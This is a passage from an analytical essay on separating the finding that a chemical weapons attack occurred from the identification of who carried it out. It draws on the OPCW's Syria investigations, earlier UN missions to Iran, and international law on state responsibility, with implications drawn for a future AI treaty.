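# Separating the finding that a weapons violation occurred from the naming of who is responsible

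## What an investigation of a suspected violation can be asked to decide

Arms control treaties forbid states to make, keep or use certain weapons. When someone alleges that a state has used one, investigators often treat whether it was used and who used it as separate questions. Most of the experience with this comes from Syria, where one international team determined whether anybody had used chemicals as weapons, and other teams then worked out who had done it. In some other cases, governments have named those responsible themselves. The drafters of an international agreement on artificial intelligence will face a similar choice. Its inspectors might only detect a forbidden training run (the large computing job that produces an AI model), or they might also name the company or government behind it.

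Naming who is responsible is usually called "attribution", a term used loosely. It can mean identification, a factual conclusion about which person, unit, group or government carried out an act. It can also mean state responsibility, the legal conclusion that this actor's conduct counts as the conduct of a state. Both differ from an occurrence finding, the conclusion that a prohibited act took place, whoever did it.

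### One attack, five questions

At about three in the afternoon on 25 March 2017, a Syrian Arab Air Force helicopter from Hama airbase dropped a cylinder on the hospital in Ltamenah, Syria. The cylinder broke through the roof, ruptured and released chlorine, which affected at least 30 people. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2020), which implements the treaty banning such weapons, published this account in the first report of its Investigation and Identification Team (IIT). The IIT's job is to name the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. It reasoned that operations of this kind happen only on orders from the highest levels of the Syrian armed forces, but it could not establish the specific chain of command behind this one.

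A government with that account in front of it might still want to know five different things.

| Question | Name of the answer | Who normally gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone use a banned weapon? | Occurrence finding | A technical investigation; in Syria, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) |
| Who used it? | Identification | In Syria, the IIT; elsewhere, often governments |
| Does that actor's conduct count as a state's? | State responsibility | An international court if a case reaches one, otherwise governments |
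| Did a state break the treaty? | Non-compliance determination | The treaty's member states, acting together |
| Is a named person guilty of a crime? | Criminal verdict | A national or international criminal court |

According to the OPCW, the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) has a mandate to determine whether chemical weapons were used, which does not include identifying those responsible.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. The IIT named the armed group ISIL as the user of sulfur mustard in the Syrian town of Marea in 2015, having found that only ISIL had the means, motive and capability. That identified a user, but no state whose forces had used the weapon. Similarly, if a rebel group released real chlorine to frame the government, that would still be "use of chemical weapons" on the OPCW's reading of the treaty, and a finding that use occurred would be just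 as correct as if the government had done it.

A state can also break the treaty without using chemical weapons itself, either by helping or encouraging someone else to use them or by failing to investigate and punish their use by private people on its territory. In the second case, a state may have broken the treaty even though the attackers had no connection with any government.

### Who decides under the Chemical Weapons Convention

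Every state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention promises never to use chemical weapons under any circumstances. Whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends largely on the purpose it is meant for, so chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, can become one when someone drops it on a hospital. *Article VIII* of the convention set up the OPCW to oversee the treaty and gave it three organs.

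The Technical Secretariat is the professional staff, made up of a Director-General, inspectors, and scientific and other personnel. They carry out the inspections and may not take instructions from any government. If they have doubts about a state's compliance that they cannot resolve with that state, they report them to the Executive Council. The FFM and the IIT are both part of the Secretariat.

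The Executive Council has 41 member states, which the full membership elects for two-year terms. It consults the suspected state and can ask it to correct the situation by a set date. Substantive decisions need two thirds of all Council members, or 28 votes.

Every member has one vote in the Conference of the States Parties, which reviews compliance with the treaty as a whole. The Conference first seeks consensus. If a 24-hour delay does not produce it, a two-thirds majority of members present and voting can decide. Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference can suspend the rights of a state that has ignored a request to correct its conduct, if the Council recommends doing so. It can also recommend collective measures to members, and in particularly grave cases it must bring the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

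Governments, which have allies and interests of their own, vote on whether a state broke the treaty, and the staff who hold the evidence have no vote.

### Findings of fact and findings of law

The IIT has described its limits in nearly the same words since it started publishing. In the team's fifth report, on a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita, the OPCW (2026) repeated that the team is "not a judicial body" and cannot assign individual criminal responsibility or make final findings of non-compliance. The team establishes facts that the Council and the Conference can then use to judge a state, and that courts can use to judge people.

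The mandate of the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) uses the word "perpetrators", which can suggest guilt in English, French, Russian, Spanish and Chinese, whereas the Arabic text refers simply to those who engaged in the use of chemical weapons, as the OPCW observed in a footnote. The IIT interprets the word without any criminal meaning, as anyone directly or indirectly involved in the use, whether a person, a company, an armed group or a government.

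The IIT makes factual findings and leaves legal findings to others. For the IIT, a factual finding concerns whether specific human conduct can be attributed to a particular individual or entity, such as "A helicopter of this air force dropped this cylinder." A legal finding concerns whether the conduct was wrongful under the applicable law and what liability follows, such as "Syria thereby violated the Convention."

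Some investigating bodies go further. Guidance for commissions of inquiry from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) describes three levels of analysis: what happened, whether the facts amount to violations of human rights or humanitarian law, and which entities or individuals were responsible. A single commission may work through all three. Investigations don't logically require the OPCW's narrower division, which is a decision about who should hold which power.

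The division also affects what evidence investigators collect. Before the IIT existed, the International Peace Institute (2017) noted that OPCW teams gathered evidence of use to establish violations of the Convention, but not the additional evidence a war crimes case would need. An investigator who only has to show that chlorine came out of a cylinder has little reason to ask who signed the flight order. The IIT, by contrast, compiles its records so that prosecutors can use them later, and it must supply information to the UN mechanism that prepares criminal case files on Syria.

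### When an actor's conduct counts as a state's

A state can act only through people, so international law needs rules about whose acts count as the state's. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out these rules in its articles on state responsibility, which lawyers mostly treat as a statement of customary law. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches an obligation that bound it at the time. It is responsible in the full legal sense only if both conditions are met.

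In chemical weapons cases, deciding whether a rule was breached is usually the easier part, though dates can matter. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force for Syria on 14 October 2013. Syrian use before that day could not have breached it, but customary law and the 1925 Geneva Protocol already prohibited such use.

Attribution is simplest for state organs. The conduct of any organ counts as the state's, whatever its function or rank, so the rule covers a ministry, a court, a provincial police force and an air force. It applies even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, provided it was acting in its official capacity. The missing chain of command in the Ltamenah hospital case therefore makes hardly any difference to whether Syria is responsible for the conduct of an air force crew on a military operation, though it would be a serious gap in the prosecution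 of a general.

The conduct of private people and armed groups is harder to attribute to a state. It counts as the state's if they act on its instructions, or under its direction or control, and any one of these is enough if it relates to the conduct in question. Courts have disagreed over how much control is required. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support to the contras, rebels it subsidised heavily. The court declined to treat everything the contras did as American conduct, because that would have required proof of "effective control" over the operations in which the abuses occurred. In the Tadić case of 1999, the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought this test too strict to apply in every situation. It applied a test of "overall control", under which a state must go beyond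 financing and equipping a group and take part in planning and supervising its military operations. The International Law Commission played down the conflict on the ground that the tribunal was deciding individual criminal responsibility and which rules of humanitarian law applied.

An investigator needs different evidence for each test. Suppose a government pays and arms a militia and helps to plan its campaigns, and the militia then releases chlorine on its own initiative. The attack may well be the government's act under the overall control test, but probably not under the effective control test, unless someone can show that the government controlled that particular operation.

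State ownership alone does not make a company's conduct the state's, but that conduct can be attributed to the state if the company was exercising public powers, or if the state was using its ownership or control specifically to achieve the result in question.

A state can also become responsible for conduct afterwards, by acknowledging it and adopting it as its own. Investigators can then establish responsibility from what the government did after the event, without showing that it controlled the attackers beforehand.

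Most of these rules presuppose that someone has already identified the actor. The International Law Commission quotes the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which held that attributing an act to a state requires identifying "with reasonable certainty" the actors and their association with that state. Identification therefore normally comes before state responsibility, but the boundary between them is unclear. The Commission calls attribution "a normative operation" because legal criteria, not a causal link alone, decide it. The fifth report of the OPCW's IIT leans towards treating attribution as factual, at least in its footnotes, which cite a work by the jurist G. Arangio-Ruiz whose title includes the phrase "The Factual Nature of the Attribution of Conduct to the State".

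The disagreement matters little when the helicopter belongs to an air force, because a factual finding about the crew nearly settles whether the state is responsible. It matters much more with a militia, where two people could agree on every fact about the payments, the weapons and the planning and still disagree about whose act it was.

### How sure an investigator has to be

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team uses a standard of "reasonable grounds". It needs a sufficient and reliable body of information, consistent with other information, that would allow an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe that someone was involved in the use of chemical weapons. The OPCW compares this with the test for issuing an arrest warrant in the International Criminal Court's statute. An arrest warrant comes at the start of a criminal case, before the court decides whether the person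 is guilty.

The "balance of probabilities" is a stricter standard than reasonable grounds and requires a claim to be more likely true than not. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022), an article on the International Court of Justice, describes for comparison a very similar test, "preponderance of evidence", which requires one party's evidence to have greater probative value than the other's. Proof beyond reasonable doubt is stricter than both. Aksenova and Bergsmo point out that criminal trials require it, in contrast to fact-finding missions. According to OHCHR, UN commissions of inquiry have mostly used reasonable grounds or the closely related "reasonable suspicion". A few, including the commission on Libya in 2011, have used the balance of probabilities.

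Investigators can apply the standard of "reasonable grounds" to different claims. The UN's Syria commission applied it to whether an incident occurred, while the Darfur commission of 2004 used "reasonable suspicion" for whether a particular person took part in a crime. A reader who sees only "reasonable grounds" on a report's cover can't tell which of these claims the investigators believed, or whether they believed both equally.

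The standard is also a minimum. The IIT wrote that its conclusions on Ltamenah were the only ones it could reasonably reach from the information as a whole, which sounds much more confident than an arrest warrant requires. None of the definitions translates into a percentage, so readers can tell from the label that the evidence met the standard, but not by how much it exceeded it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

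Percentages do help to show what goes wrong when investigators merge their answers. The numbers below are made up and describe no real case.

Suppose investigators think it 95% likely that someone used a chemical weapon. If someone did, they think it 70% likely that the user was actor X. "X did it" can be true only if there was an attack at all, so its probability is the product of the two:

P(X did it) = P(use) × P(X, given use) = 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665

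If a weapon was 95% likely to have been used, and X is 70% likely to be the user if there was any use, the probability that X carried out an attack is 66.5%. There is a 28.5% chance that someone else did and a 5% chance that there was no attack. The probability for X is also 66.5% if use is only 70% likely but X is 95% likely to be the user if there was any use.

| | Strong evidence of use, weaker evidence against X | Weaker evidence of use, strong evidence against X |
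|---|---|---|
| Someone used the weapon | 95% | 70% |
| X was the user, given use | 70% | 95% |
| **X did it** | **66.5%** | **66.5%** |
| Someone else did it | 28.5% | 3.5% |
| Nobody did it | 5% | 30% |
| Use, if it turns out that X did not do it | about 85% | about 10% |

A body that published only a combined verdict on whether a violation occurred and who was responsible could issue the same figure whether the evidence of use was strong or weak. Investigators need flight records and intercepted messages to identify who was responsible when the evidence of use is strong, but they need better samples when it is weak.

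The last row matters most when an accusation fails. Suppose X produces a perfect alibi that has no other bearing on whether there was an attack. If the evidence of use was strong, someone else probably carried out an attack (0.285 ÷ 0.335, or about 85%). If it was weak, there was probably no attack, and the probability of use drops to about 10% (0.035 ÷ 0.335). A reader who had seen only the 66.5% figure could not tell which of these conclusions to draw.

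Confidence thresholds cause a related problem when an investigation can reach only one verdict. Suppose a treaty body announces a conclusion only when it is at least 90% sure, and it has strong evidence of a chemical attack but weaker evidence that X was responsible. If it could decide the two questions separately, it could announce the attack without naming X. If its rules allowed only the verdict "X used a chemical weapon", it would have to say nothing about an attack that almost certainly took place. Lowering the threshold to 50% would let it announce that verdict, but it would then be publicly accusing X despite a better than one in four chance that somebody else was to blame.

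Each further question lowers the probability again. Suppose X is a militia and, if X carried out the attack, there is a 60% chance that a government directed it. The probability that the government directed an attack by X is then 0.665 × 0.60, or just under 40%. This conclusion is less likely than not, even though each step towards it was more likely than not.

One piece of evidence often supports several findings. If a witness reports hearing a helicopter just before the gas spread, that testimony makes it more likely both that there was an attack and that whichever side had helicopters was responsible. If the witness turns out to have lied, investigators have to lower both estimates and work out how far each depended on the testimony.

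## Writing the mandate and deciding who may name a perpetrator

A mandate sets out which questions an investigating team may answer. Governments usually write it before anyone has collected a sample, and some may already have a good idea of what the samples will show. Drafters have tried four designs.

| Mandate | Example | What the team may conclude about the perpetrator |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence only | The UN mission to Iran in 1984; the FFM in Syria | Nothing |
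| Occurrence, then a second body | The FFM, followed from 2015 to 2017 by the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) | The second body may name the perpetrator of an attack that the first has confirmed |
| Both in one body | The OPCW since 2018 | The organisation's own staff may name the perpetrator |
| Occurrence, plus facts that help to identify the violator | On-site inspections under the nuclear test-ban treaty | The team gathers evidence and leaves the conclusion to others |

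### Missions that could only establish use

In the early 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of involvement in chemical attacks in Afghanistan, Laos and Cambodia, some of them with a toxin known as "yellow rain". The Congressional Research Service report *Yellow Rain and Related Issues* separated the evidence that someone had used such weapons from the evidence that the Soviet Union was implicated. The UN General Assembly ordered an investigation in December 1980, and its experts interviewed refugees in Thailand the following November, but they did not get into any of the three countries. They eventually reported that they could not call the allegations proven, but could not disregard the circumstantial evidence. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and other scientists later argued that the yellow spots were bee droppings. Permission to name a culprit would not have helped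 the UN team, because it lacked the access it needed to show that there had been an attack.

The next UN investigators did get access, because the country that invited them was the victim. Iran first complained to the United Nations in November 1983 that Iraq was using chemical weapons against it. Iraq wanted the UN to deal with the war as a whole, but the Secretary-General sent a team anyway, citing the moral responsibilities of his office. The United Nations' *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General* (1984) records that he asked four specialists, from Sweden, Spain, Australia and Switzerland, to determine whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Iran and, if so, of what type and to what extent.

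The specialists spent six days in Iran, where they examined bombs near the front and took samples of the liquid inside one. Laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland identified the liquid as mustard gas. A later sample, from liquid that Iranian Revolutionary Guards had collected from another bomb, contained the nerve agent tabun. The team concluded unanimously that aerial bombs had delivered both agents in the areas it inspected, but that it had too little time to determine the extent of their use.

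The specialists' conclusions did not mention Iraq. They had recorded the Revolutionary Guards' account of three Iraqi aircraft, a MiG, a Sukhoi and a Mirage, and the bombs had landed among Iranian units when Iran was at war only with Iraq, so few readers can have doubted who dropped them. But nobody had asked the team who was responsible, and when the Secretary-General passed on its findings, he condemned the use of chemical weapons "wherever and whenever this may occur".

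Two years later the Secretary-General did name Iraq, telling the Security Council that the specialists had confirmed the use of chemical weapons by Iraqi forces against Iranian forces. The same specialists had gone back in February 1986, except for one who could not travel but helped to evaluate the findings. According to the United Nations' *Rapport de la mission envoyée par le Secrétaire général* (1986), their mandate now covered the circumstances of chemical weapons use as well as its type and extent, and they questioned a captured Iraqi pilot about his part in it. The mandate still did not instruct them to identify anyone. The addition of the word "circumstances" seems to have left enough room to name Iraq, and the specialists' dismay that the attacks had grown worse since their earlier reports seems to have contributed.

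The Security Council's language changed too. On 24 February 1986, before the mission reported, the Council deplored the use of chemical weapons in the war without naming a user, and Iran complained that it should have condemned Iraq by name. On 21 March, after receiving the specialists' findings, its members condemned Iraq's continued use of chemical weapons. Iraq still went on using them, most notoriously against the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988.

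These improvised missions grew into a standing arrangement, the Secretary-General's Mechanism. In March 1985 the president of the Security Council asked the Secretary-General whether he could arrange to investigate new allegations quickly, and he replied that he would call on the 1984 team again. The General Assembly asked him in 1987 to investigate reports from any member state of chemical or biological weapons use, the Security Council encouraged him to do so in 1988, and experts then wrote guidelines. An investigation under the Mechanism can start without a Security Council vote, so no permanent member can veto it. The founding resolution asks the Secretary-General to ascertain "the facts of the matter", which could in principle include who was responsible. But the mission that investigated the 2013 sarin attack at Ghouta, near Damascus, under the Mechanism had no authority to attribute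 blame. Neither did the FFM, which the OPCW's Director-General created in April 2014 under his general authority to uphold the Convention.

There are sensible reasons for writing a mandate this narrowly. A government at war is probably more willing to admit inspectors who cannot accuse it. Inspectors also need promises of safe passage from every side, and a commander who expects to be named in their report has less reason to give one. Chemists and doctors can use laboratory results to defend a finding of mustard gas, but a finding about who dropped it draws them into arguments over flight records, motives and whether witnesses are honest.

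The Syrian record gives these reasons only partial support. The FFM reached Douma, near Damascus, after a suspected chlorine attack in April 2018. But the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Confirms Chlorine Use. It's Time to Assign Blame* reports that Russian and Syrian forces kept the team out of the town for a week, supposedly because it lacked a proper mandate. The team came under fire on a reconnaissance visit and first inspected a site two weeks after the attack, by which time someone had moved the gas cylinder and removed its metal frame and fins. Four years earlier, attackers had forced an FFM convoy to turn back from Kafr Zita despite assurances from both sides in the war. No OPCW team had the power to name a perpetrator at the time of either incident.

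Not naming the perpetrator also did little to protect the scientists' reputation for neutrality. The Assad government and its defenders routinely challenged the FFM's findings, according to *To Blame or Not to Blame?* on the Middle East website Al-Bab. If people believe that only one side has the means to carry out an attack, a finding that the attack took place already sounds like an accusation against that side. Iraq had reacted similarly in 1984. In a letter that the United Nations (2002) circulated, Iran recalled that Iraqi officials had refused to let the specialists into Iraq, opposed their trip to Iran, and suggested that Iran might have fabricated the evidence.

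### A second body that had to wait for the first

By the summer of 2015 the FFM had confirmed several chlorine attacks in Syria, but no international body had the job of finding out who was behind them. On 7 August the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2235, which created the JIM, a joint body of the UN and the OPCW. Its mandate was to identify "to the greatest extent feasible" the individuals, entities, groups or governments that perpetrated, organised or sponsored chemical attacks in Syria, or were otherwise involved in them. A UN fact sheet, *OPCW–UN Joint Investigative Mechanism* (2018), reproduces the mandate.

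The JIM had a broad mandate, except that it could investigate an incident only if the FFM had determined that the incident involved, or likely involved, the use of chemicals as weapons.

The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Third report* (2016) describes how its three-member leadership panel picked nine of the FFM's confirmed incidents for closer study. The panel accepted the FFM's evidence "as is", without reviewing the FFM's methods or the truthfulness of its sources. For each case, investigators tried to establish the time, the weather, the point of impact, the munition, how and from what direction it had arrived, and the damage and injuries it had caused. The panel graded the evidence for its conclusions as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient, and reported when there was too little to reach one. It had to devise much of this approach itself because it knew of no earlier investigation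 set up to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks.

Dividing the work like this lets the technical team go on collecting samples without becoming the accuser, and lets the second body hire people with military and criminal expertise. New investigators may also catch mistakes. The Trench, a disarmament blog, described the JIM as essentially a peer review of the FFM's reports and noted that it had corrected some findings.

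The JIM accepted the FFM's underlying evidence "as is" and did not check how the FFM had chosen or tested its witnesses, so its peer review was not an audit. The JIM could discover an error by investigating the same attack again, but if an unreliable witness had persuaded the FFM, the JIM might have repeated the mistake. Syria's government made a similar complaint in a 17-page response to the JIM's first findings, objecting to the JIM's reliance on what the government called "unprofessional and politicised" FFM reports.

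The condition also delayed the JIM's investigations. Debris and witnesses are easiest to find in the first days after an attack, when only the FFM had a role, and it was not looking for a perpetrator. Some of the attacks were more than two years old when the JIM examined them. Some of the material had no record of who had handled it, and the fighting kept investigators away from the sites. The JIM also could not compel anyone to hand over documents or give an interview.

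Even so, Syria cooperated with the JIM more than one would expect from the argument about host consent. It signed an agreement on the JIM's status in December 2015, let the JIM open a liaison office in Damascus and received its investigators on four technical visits, knowing that they might name the Syrian government. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that the same government later refused to cooperate with the IIT. Both bodies had the power to accuse Syria. One difference is that Syria's ally Russia had voted for the JIM and against the decision behind the IIT. Access may therefore depend at least as much on who authorised a team as on what the team may conclude, though it is hard to be sure from only two cases.

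Over two years the JIM examined eleven cases and named a perpetrator in six. It held the Syrian government responsible for four attacks and ISIL for two.

The Security Council had created the JIM for one year, so any extension needed a Council vote. Russia accepted the first renewal, resolution 2319 of November 2016, after its ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, had pressed for more attention to terrorists and for a mandate extending beyond Syria. The compromise text encouraged the JIM to consult the UN's counter-terrorism bodies but kept its work confined to Syria. In 2017 Russia vetoed further renewal three times, first on 24 October, two days before the JIM blamed the Syrian government for the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun, and twice more in November. The JIM closed on 17 November. After the Douma attack in April 2018, the United States proposed a new body with power to identify perpetrators,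 but Russia vetoed it despite majority support in the Council.

The expiry date mattered as much as the veto. A permanent member that wants to stop an investigation with no fixed end needs a majority to close it, and any other permanent member can veto the attempt. When the mandate lapses every year, a single permanent member can end the investigation by vetoing its renewal. Short mandates make it easier to agree to an investigation, which may explain why this one passed unanimously, but they also leave investigators dependent on governments whose allies they may be about to name.

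### Giving the OPCW the power to identify

With the Security Council blocked, governments that wanted an investigator turned to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. Eleven states called for a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, and more than 64 backed the request, according to *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018). The Conference met in The Hague on 26 and 27 June 2018.

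The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records a contested meeting in which even the agenda went to a vote. Britain proposed a draft decision with the support of 30 other countries. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment, and none received more than 23 votes. Russia and China withdrew a rival draft in favour of one from Burundi, and Burundi withdrew its draft after the British one passed by 82 votes to 24. Opposition extended beyond Syria's close allies. India voted against all five amendments and the decision, and South Africa and the Philippines also voted against the decision.

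The decision needed a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. That meant 71 of the 106 votes cast, and it passed with 11 to spare. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, also counted 26 abstentions, which do not count as votes. If they had, the threshold would have been 88 of 132, and the proposal would have failed by six votes. The decision was legally secure under the voting rule, but a large minority of the membership had opposed it or declined to support it.

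Paragraph 10 is the central provision of the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018). In it, the Conference decided that the Secretariat must set up a way to "identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria by "identifying and reporting on all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons. The paragraph covers incidents in which the FFM has found use or likely use, and cases on which the JIM has not issued a report. The Secretariat must report regularly to the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General.

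So both steps remained, but within one organisation. The FFM still goes first, and the IIT, which the Secretariat set up under paragraph 10, takes over once the FFM has found that chemical weapons were used or likely used. The Trench points out that the IIT therefore cannot investigate the Ghouta attack, because the FFM did not yet exist in August 2013. The IIT also cannot reopen cases that the JIM had already assessed. Unlike the JIM's mandate, paragraph 10 has no expiry date.

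The vote created the power to assign responsibility but did not set up a body to use it. Al-Bab's *Syria chemical attacks* (2018) reports that Russia and China tried and failed that November to obstruct the creation of an attribution mechanism. The members then approved its funding. An investigation with no expiry date still needs a budget, which gives its opponents one regular chance to challenge it, but they need other governments to join them.

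Paragraph 10 applies only to Syria. Paragraph 20 covers other countries. If a state is investigating a possible chemical attack on its own territory and asks for help, the Director-General can provide technical expertise to identify the perpetrators, organisers and sponsors, and can bring in outside experts. Britain had an obvious interest in this provision because someone had poisoned a former Russian spy there a few months earlier. In paragraph 19, the Conference set the wider aim of making all chemical attacks easier to attribute, wherever they occur.

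The power in paragraph 20 is much weaker than that ambition because it depends on a request from the state where the attack took place. A government attacked from abroad may well make that request, but a government that has poisoned one of its own citizens at home is unlikely to. In Syria, by contrast, the Secretariat can investigate without the government's consent, although the government can still keep investigators away from witnesses and airbases.

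Supporters of OPCW attribution mostly argued that it was needed for accountability. A report that only confirms chlorine was used does not give prosecutors a suspect. Amnesty International, in *OPCW resolution a crucial step towards identifying those behind chemical weapons violations* (2018), welcomed the vote as a step towards bringing war criminals to account and stressed that courts could now use the OPCW's findings and evidence. It added that the decision signalled to perpetrators that they would be brought to justice. That was optimistic, since the OPCW cannot arrest or try anyone, but courts do need someone to collect the evidence.

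Deterrence is harder to demonstrate. When the JIM came up for renewal in 2016, the United States argued that its existence had reduced the number of attacks and so saved lives. The JIM had publicly blamed Syrian forces in August and October of that year. It was still operating when three attacks hit Ltamenah in late March 2017 and another hit Khan Shaykhun on 4 April. International investigators later attributed all four to the Syrian government. There might have been more attacks without the JIM, but naming Syrian forces did not prevent these four. A commander who expects a veto to protect him after he is named has little reason to change his plans.

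### Whether the Conference was entitled to do this

G.V. Kalamanov, the head of the Russian delegation, told the session after the vote that the decision was illegitimate. In his *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), he argued that neither the Conference, the Executive Council nor the Secretariat had a mandate to attribute violations of the Convention, and that members could create one only by amending the treaty under Article XV. He said that only the Security Council could take coercive measures against states, and he considered attribution one of the most important parts of that power. He also complained that states were acquiring obligations they had not accepted when they signed. He added that the OPCW had no right to evaluate the work of the JIM, which it had not established and on whose results the Security Council had taken no decision.

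The decision's supporters relied chiefly on Article VIII of the Convention. Paragraph 19 lets the Conference consider the powers and functions of the Secretariat and take decisions on any matter related to the Convention that a member raises. Paragraph 20 requires the Conference to oversee the Convention's implementation, act to promote its object and purpose, and review compliance.

The treaty text favours the supporters against the claim that no organ of the OPCW may deal with attribution at all. It is hard to see how the Conference could review compliance with a ban on using chemical weapons if it could never learn which member had used them. The Executive Council must consider "cases of non-compliance" and consult the states involved, which it can do only if someone has worked out which states those are.

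Russia's argument is stronger when applied to the Secretariat. The Convention requires the Secretariat to carry out the verification measures "provided for" in the treaty, and it does not expressly provide for a team that identifies perpetrators. The Conference may give the Secretariat guidelines, but only in accordance with the Convention. Part XI of the Verification Annex deals with investigations of alleged use, and its paragraph 26 is the closest the treaty comes to an express authorisation. It requires investigators to include in their report any information they come across that might help identify the origin of the weapons, for example through impurities in a sample. The Conference cited this paragraph in the preamble to its decision, and the reference to "origin" in paragraph 10 of the decision closely follows it.

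A weapon's origin does not establish who used it, though, since rebels could steal sarin from a government depot and release it. Paragraph 26 provides for inspectors to report clues about where a weapon came from, but it does not by itself authorise a finding about who fired it. The decision therefore also needs the Conference's general powers under Article VIII. Those powers are broad enough to make the supporters' reading the better one, partly because paragraph 10 creates a duty for the Secretariat and does not itself require states to do anything new. Still, that reading is an inference from general powers, and a government could reject it without being absurd.

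The claim that attribution belongs to the Security Council is weaker. The UN Charter gives the Council "primary" rather than exclusive responsibility for peace and security, and the Conference repeated the word "primary" in its decision. The Council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force, and it presumably needs to know whom to direct them against, but that does not prevent other bodies from identifying perpetrators. The Conference has the same need because it has penalties of its own under Article XII. Identifying a perpetrator, such as the pilot of a helicopter, is also not a coercive measure. The JIM had identified perpetrators in six cases without any coercive measure following automatically.

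The dispute arises partly because the word "attribution" is ambiguous. Kalamanov objected to attribution "for violating the Convention", which sounds like a determination of non-compliance, but paragraph 10 authorises only the identification of perpetrators.

But the Conference went beyond paragraph 10. In paragraph 6 it condemned the attacks for which the JIM had held Syria responsible. In paragraph 7 it concluded that Syria's use of these weapons showed, "by direct implication", that Syria had failed to declare and destroy its whole arsenal. That conclusion is very close to a verdict on a member's compliance, and it rests on another body's investigation, so Russia's complaint about evaluating the JIM deserves a more serious answer than its complaint about the IIT. The answer is probably that the Conference may consider relevant information from any source when it reviews compliance. Even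 so, a government that wanted identification kept separate from judgement could reasonably have objected to voting on both in one document.

The choice of procedure mattered because Syria or Russia alone could have blocked an amendment under Article XV, which requires a majority of all member states to vote in favor and none to vote against. If Kalamanov was right that the mandate needed an amendment, the OPCW could never have used this kind of mandate to investigate who carried out chemical attacks in Syria without Syria's acquiescence. His opponents held that two thirds of those voting were enough. No court has ruled on which procedure was required.

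The dispute has also given the accused a way to reject findings without discussing the evidence. When the IIT blamed the Syrian air force for the Ltamenah attacks, Syria's foreign ministry condemned the report of the "illegitimate so-called" team (Masterson, 2020, *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*). Syria would no doubt have rejected the findings under any mandate, but it would have had one less argument if the treaty had included the power to identify perpetrators when Syria joined.

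### Gathering facts that point to a violator

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, provides for identifying violators. Under Article IV, the sole purpose of an on-site inspection is to clarify whether someone has carried out a nuclear explosion in violation of the treaty and, "to the extent possible", to gather "any facts which might assist in identifying any possible violator".

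The test-ban treaty's wording is cautious, but it requires more than the equivalent passage in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Test-ban inspectors must look for facts about the violator, while chemical weapons investigators must report clues about a weapon's origin only if they happen to collect any. The test-ban inspectors do not have to reach a conclusion, and the treaty's Executive Council of 51 member states considers whether anyone has broken the treaty.

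For most nuclear tests the second part would hardly matter. If inspectors find the cavity left by an explosion deep under a state's own test site, they will quickly work out whose it was. The second part matters for explosions at sea or in other places that no state controls, where the treaty also allows inspections. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash of light over the southern ocean that looked like a nuclear test. No government admitted to a test, and experts still disagree about whether it was one and, if so, whose. Chemical attacks in a civil war are more like this case than like an explosion at a known test site, because several armed groups may be within reach of the same town.

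A mandate of this kind addresses the JIM's biggest problem, its late arrival. The first inspectors to arrive can photograph debris, record serial numbers and take samples for comparison while the evidence is still there, even if someone else will interpret it. A host government might also accept this mandate more easily than a mandate to accuse, because it can tell itself that the inspectors will only collect facts. Under the test-ban treaty, the host's consent matters less, at least on paper, because a member state must let the team in once an inspection has been approved by thirty votes in the Executive Council.

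The drawback is that inspectors may publish facts that point clearly to one party but be unable to name it. Something like this happened with the report on Douma by the FFM, whose mandate excluded attribution. The Arms Control Association noted that many details, such as the damage to the cylinder and to the concrete balcony it had gone through, indicated that the cylinder had fallen from an aircraft, and that only the government's side had aircraft. Readers could draw the obvious conclusion, but the FFM could not defend it, explain how confident it was, or say whether it had considered other explanations. The government could denounce the report as an accusation, and its allies could reply that nobody had been accused. We don't know whether test-ban inspectors would end up in the same position, because the treaty has not entered into force and nobody has carried out an inspection under it.

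## Establishing that a weapon was used without naming the user

By the spring of 2024 the FFM had reported on 74 alleged chemical attacks in Syria and concluded that someone had used, or probably used, chemical weapons in 20 of them. The OPCW counted 14 cases involving chlorine, three involving sarin and three involving mustard agent. The FFM did not confirm the other 54 allegations, which suggests that it did not accept allegations automatically.

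One of the 20 was Douma, where 43 people reportedly died on 7 April 2018. The OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2019) describes each step of the investigation, and two OPCW inspectors later disputed the result.

### Deciding to investigate and reaching the site

On 7 April, reports of two attacks in Douma, at about four in the afternoon and half past seven in the evening, spread through social media and the press. Estimates of the dead ranged from 40 to 70, and people disagreed about whether the chemical was chlorine, sarin or both. The OPCW's Information Cell searched news sites, blogs and the websites of non-governmental organisations, and rated the allegation as highly credible. The Director-General then ordered an on-site investigation. Syria also asked for one, on the day the OPCW announced that it intended to send a team.

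This step only determines where to look, so a mistake here does not directly invalidate a finding, but it does affect what can be concluded from the totals. The FFM's reports up to March 2019 covered only a small proportion of the alleged attacks, according to Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*, so the 20 confirmed cases are a poor guide to how many attacks there were.

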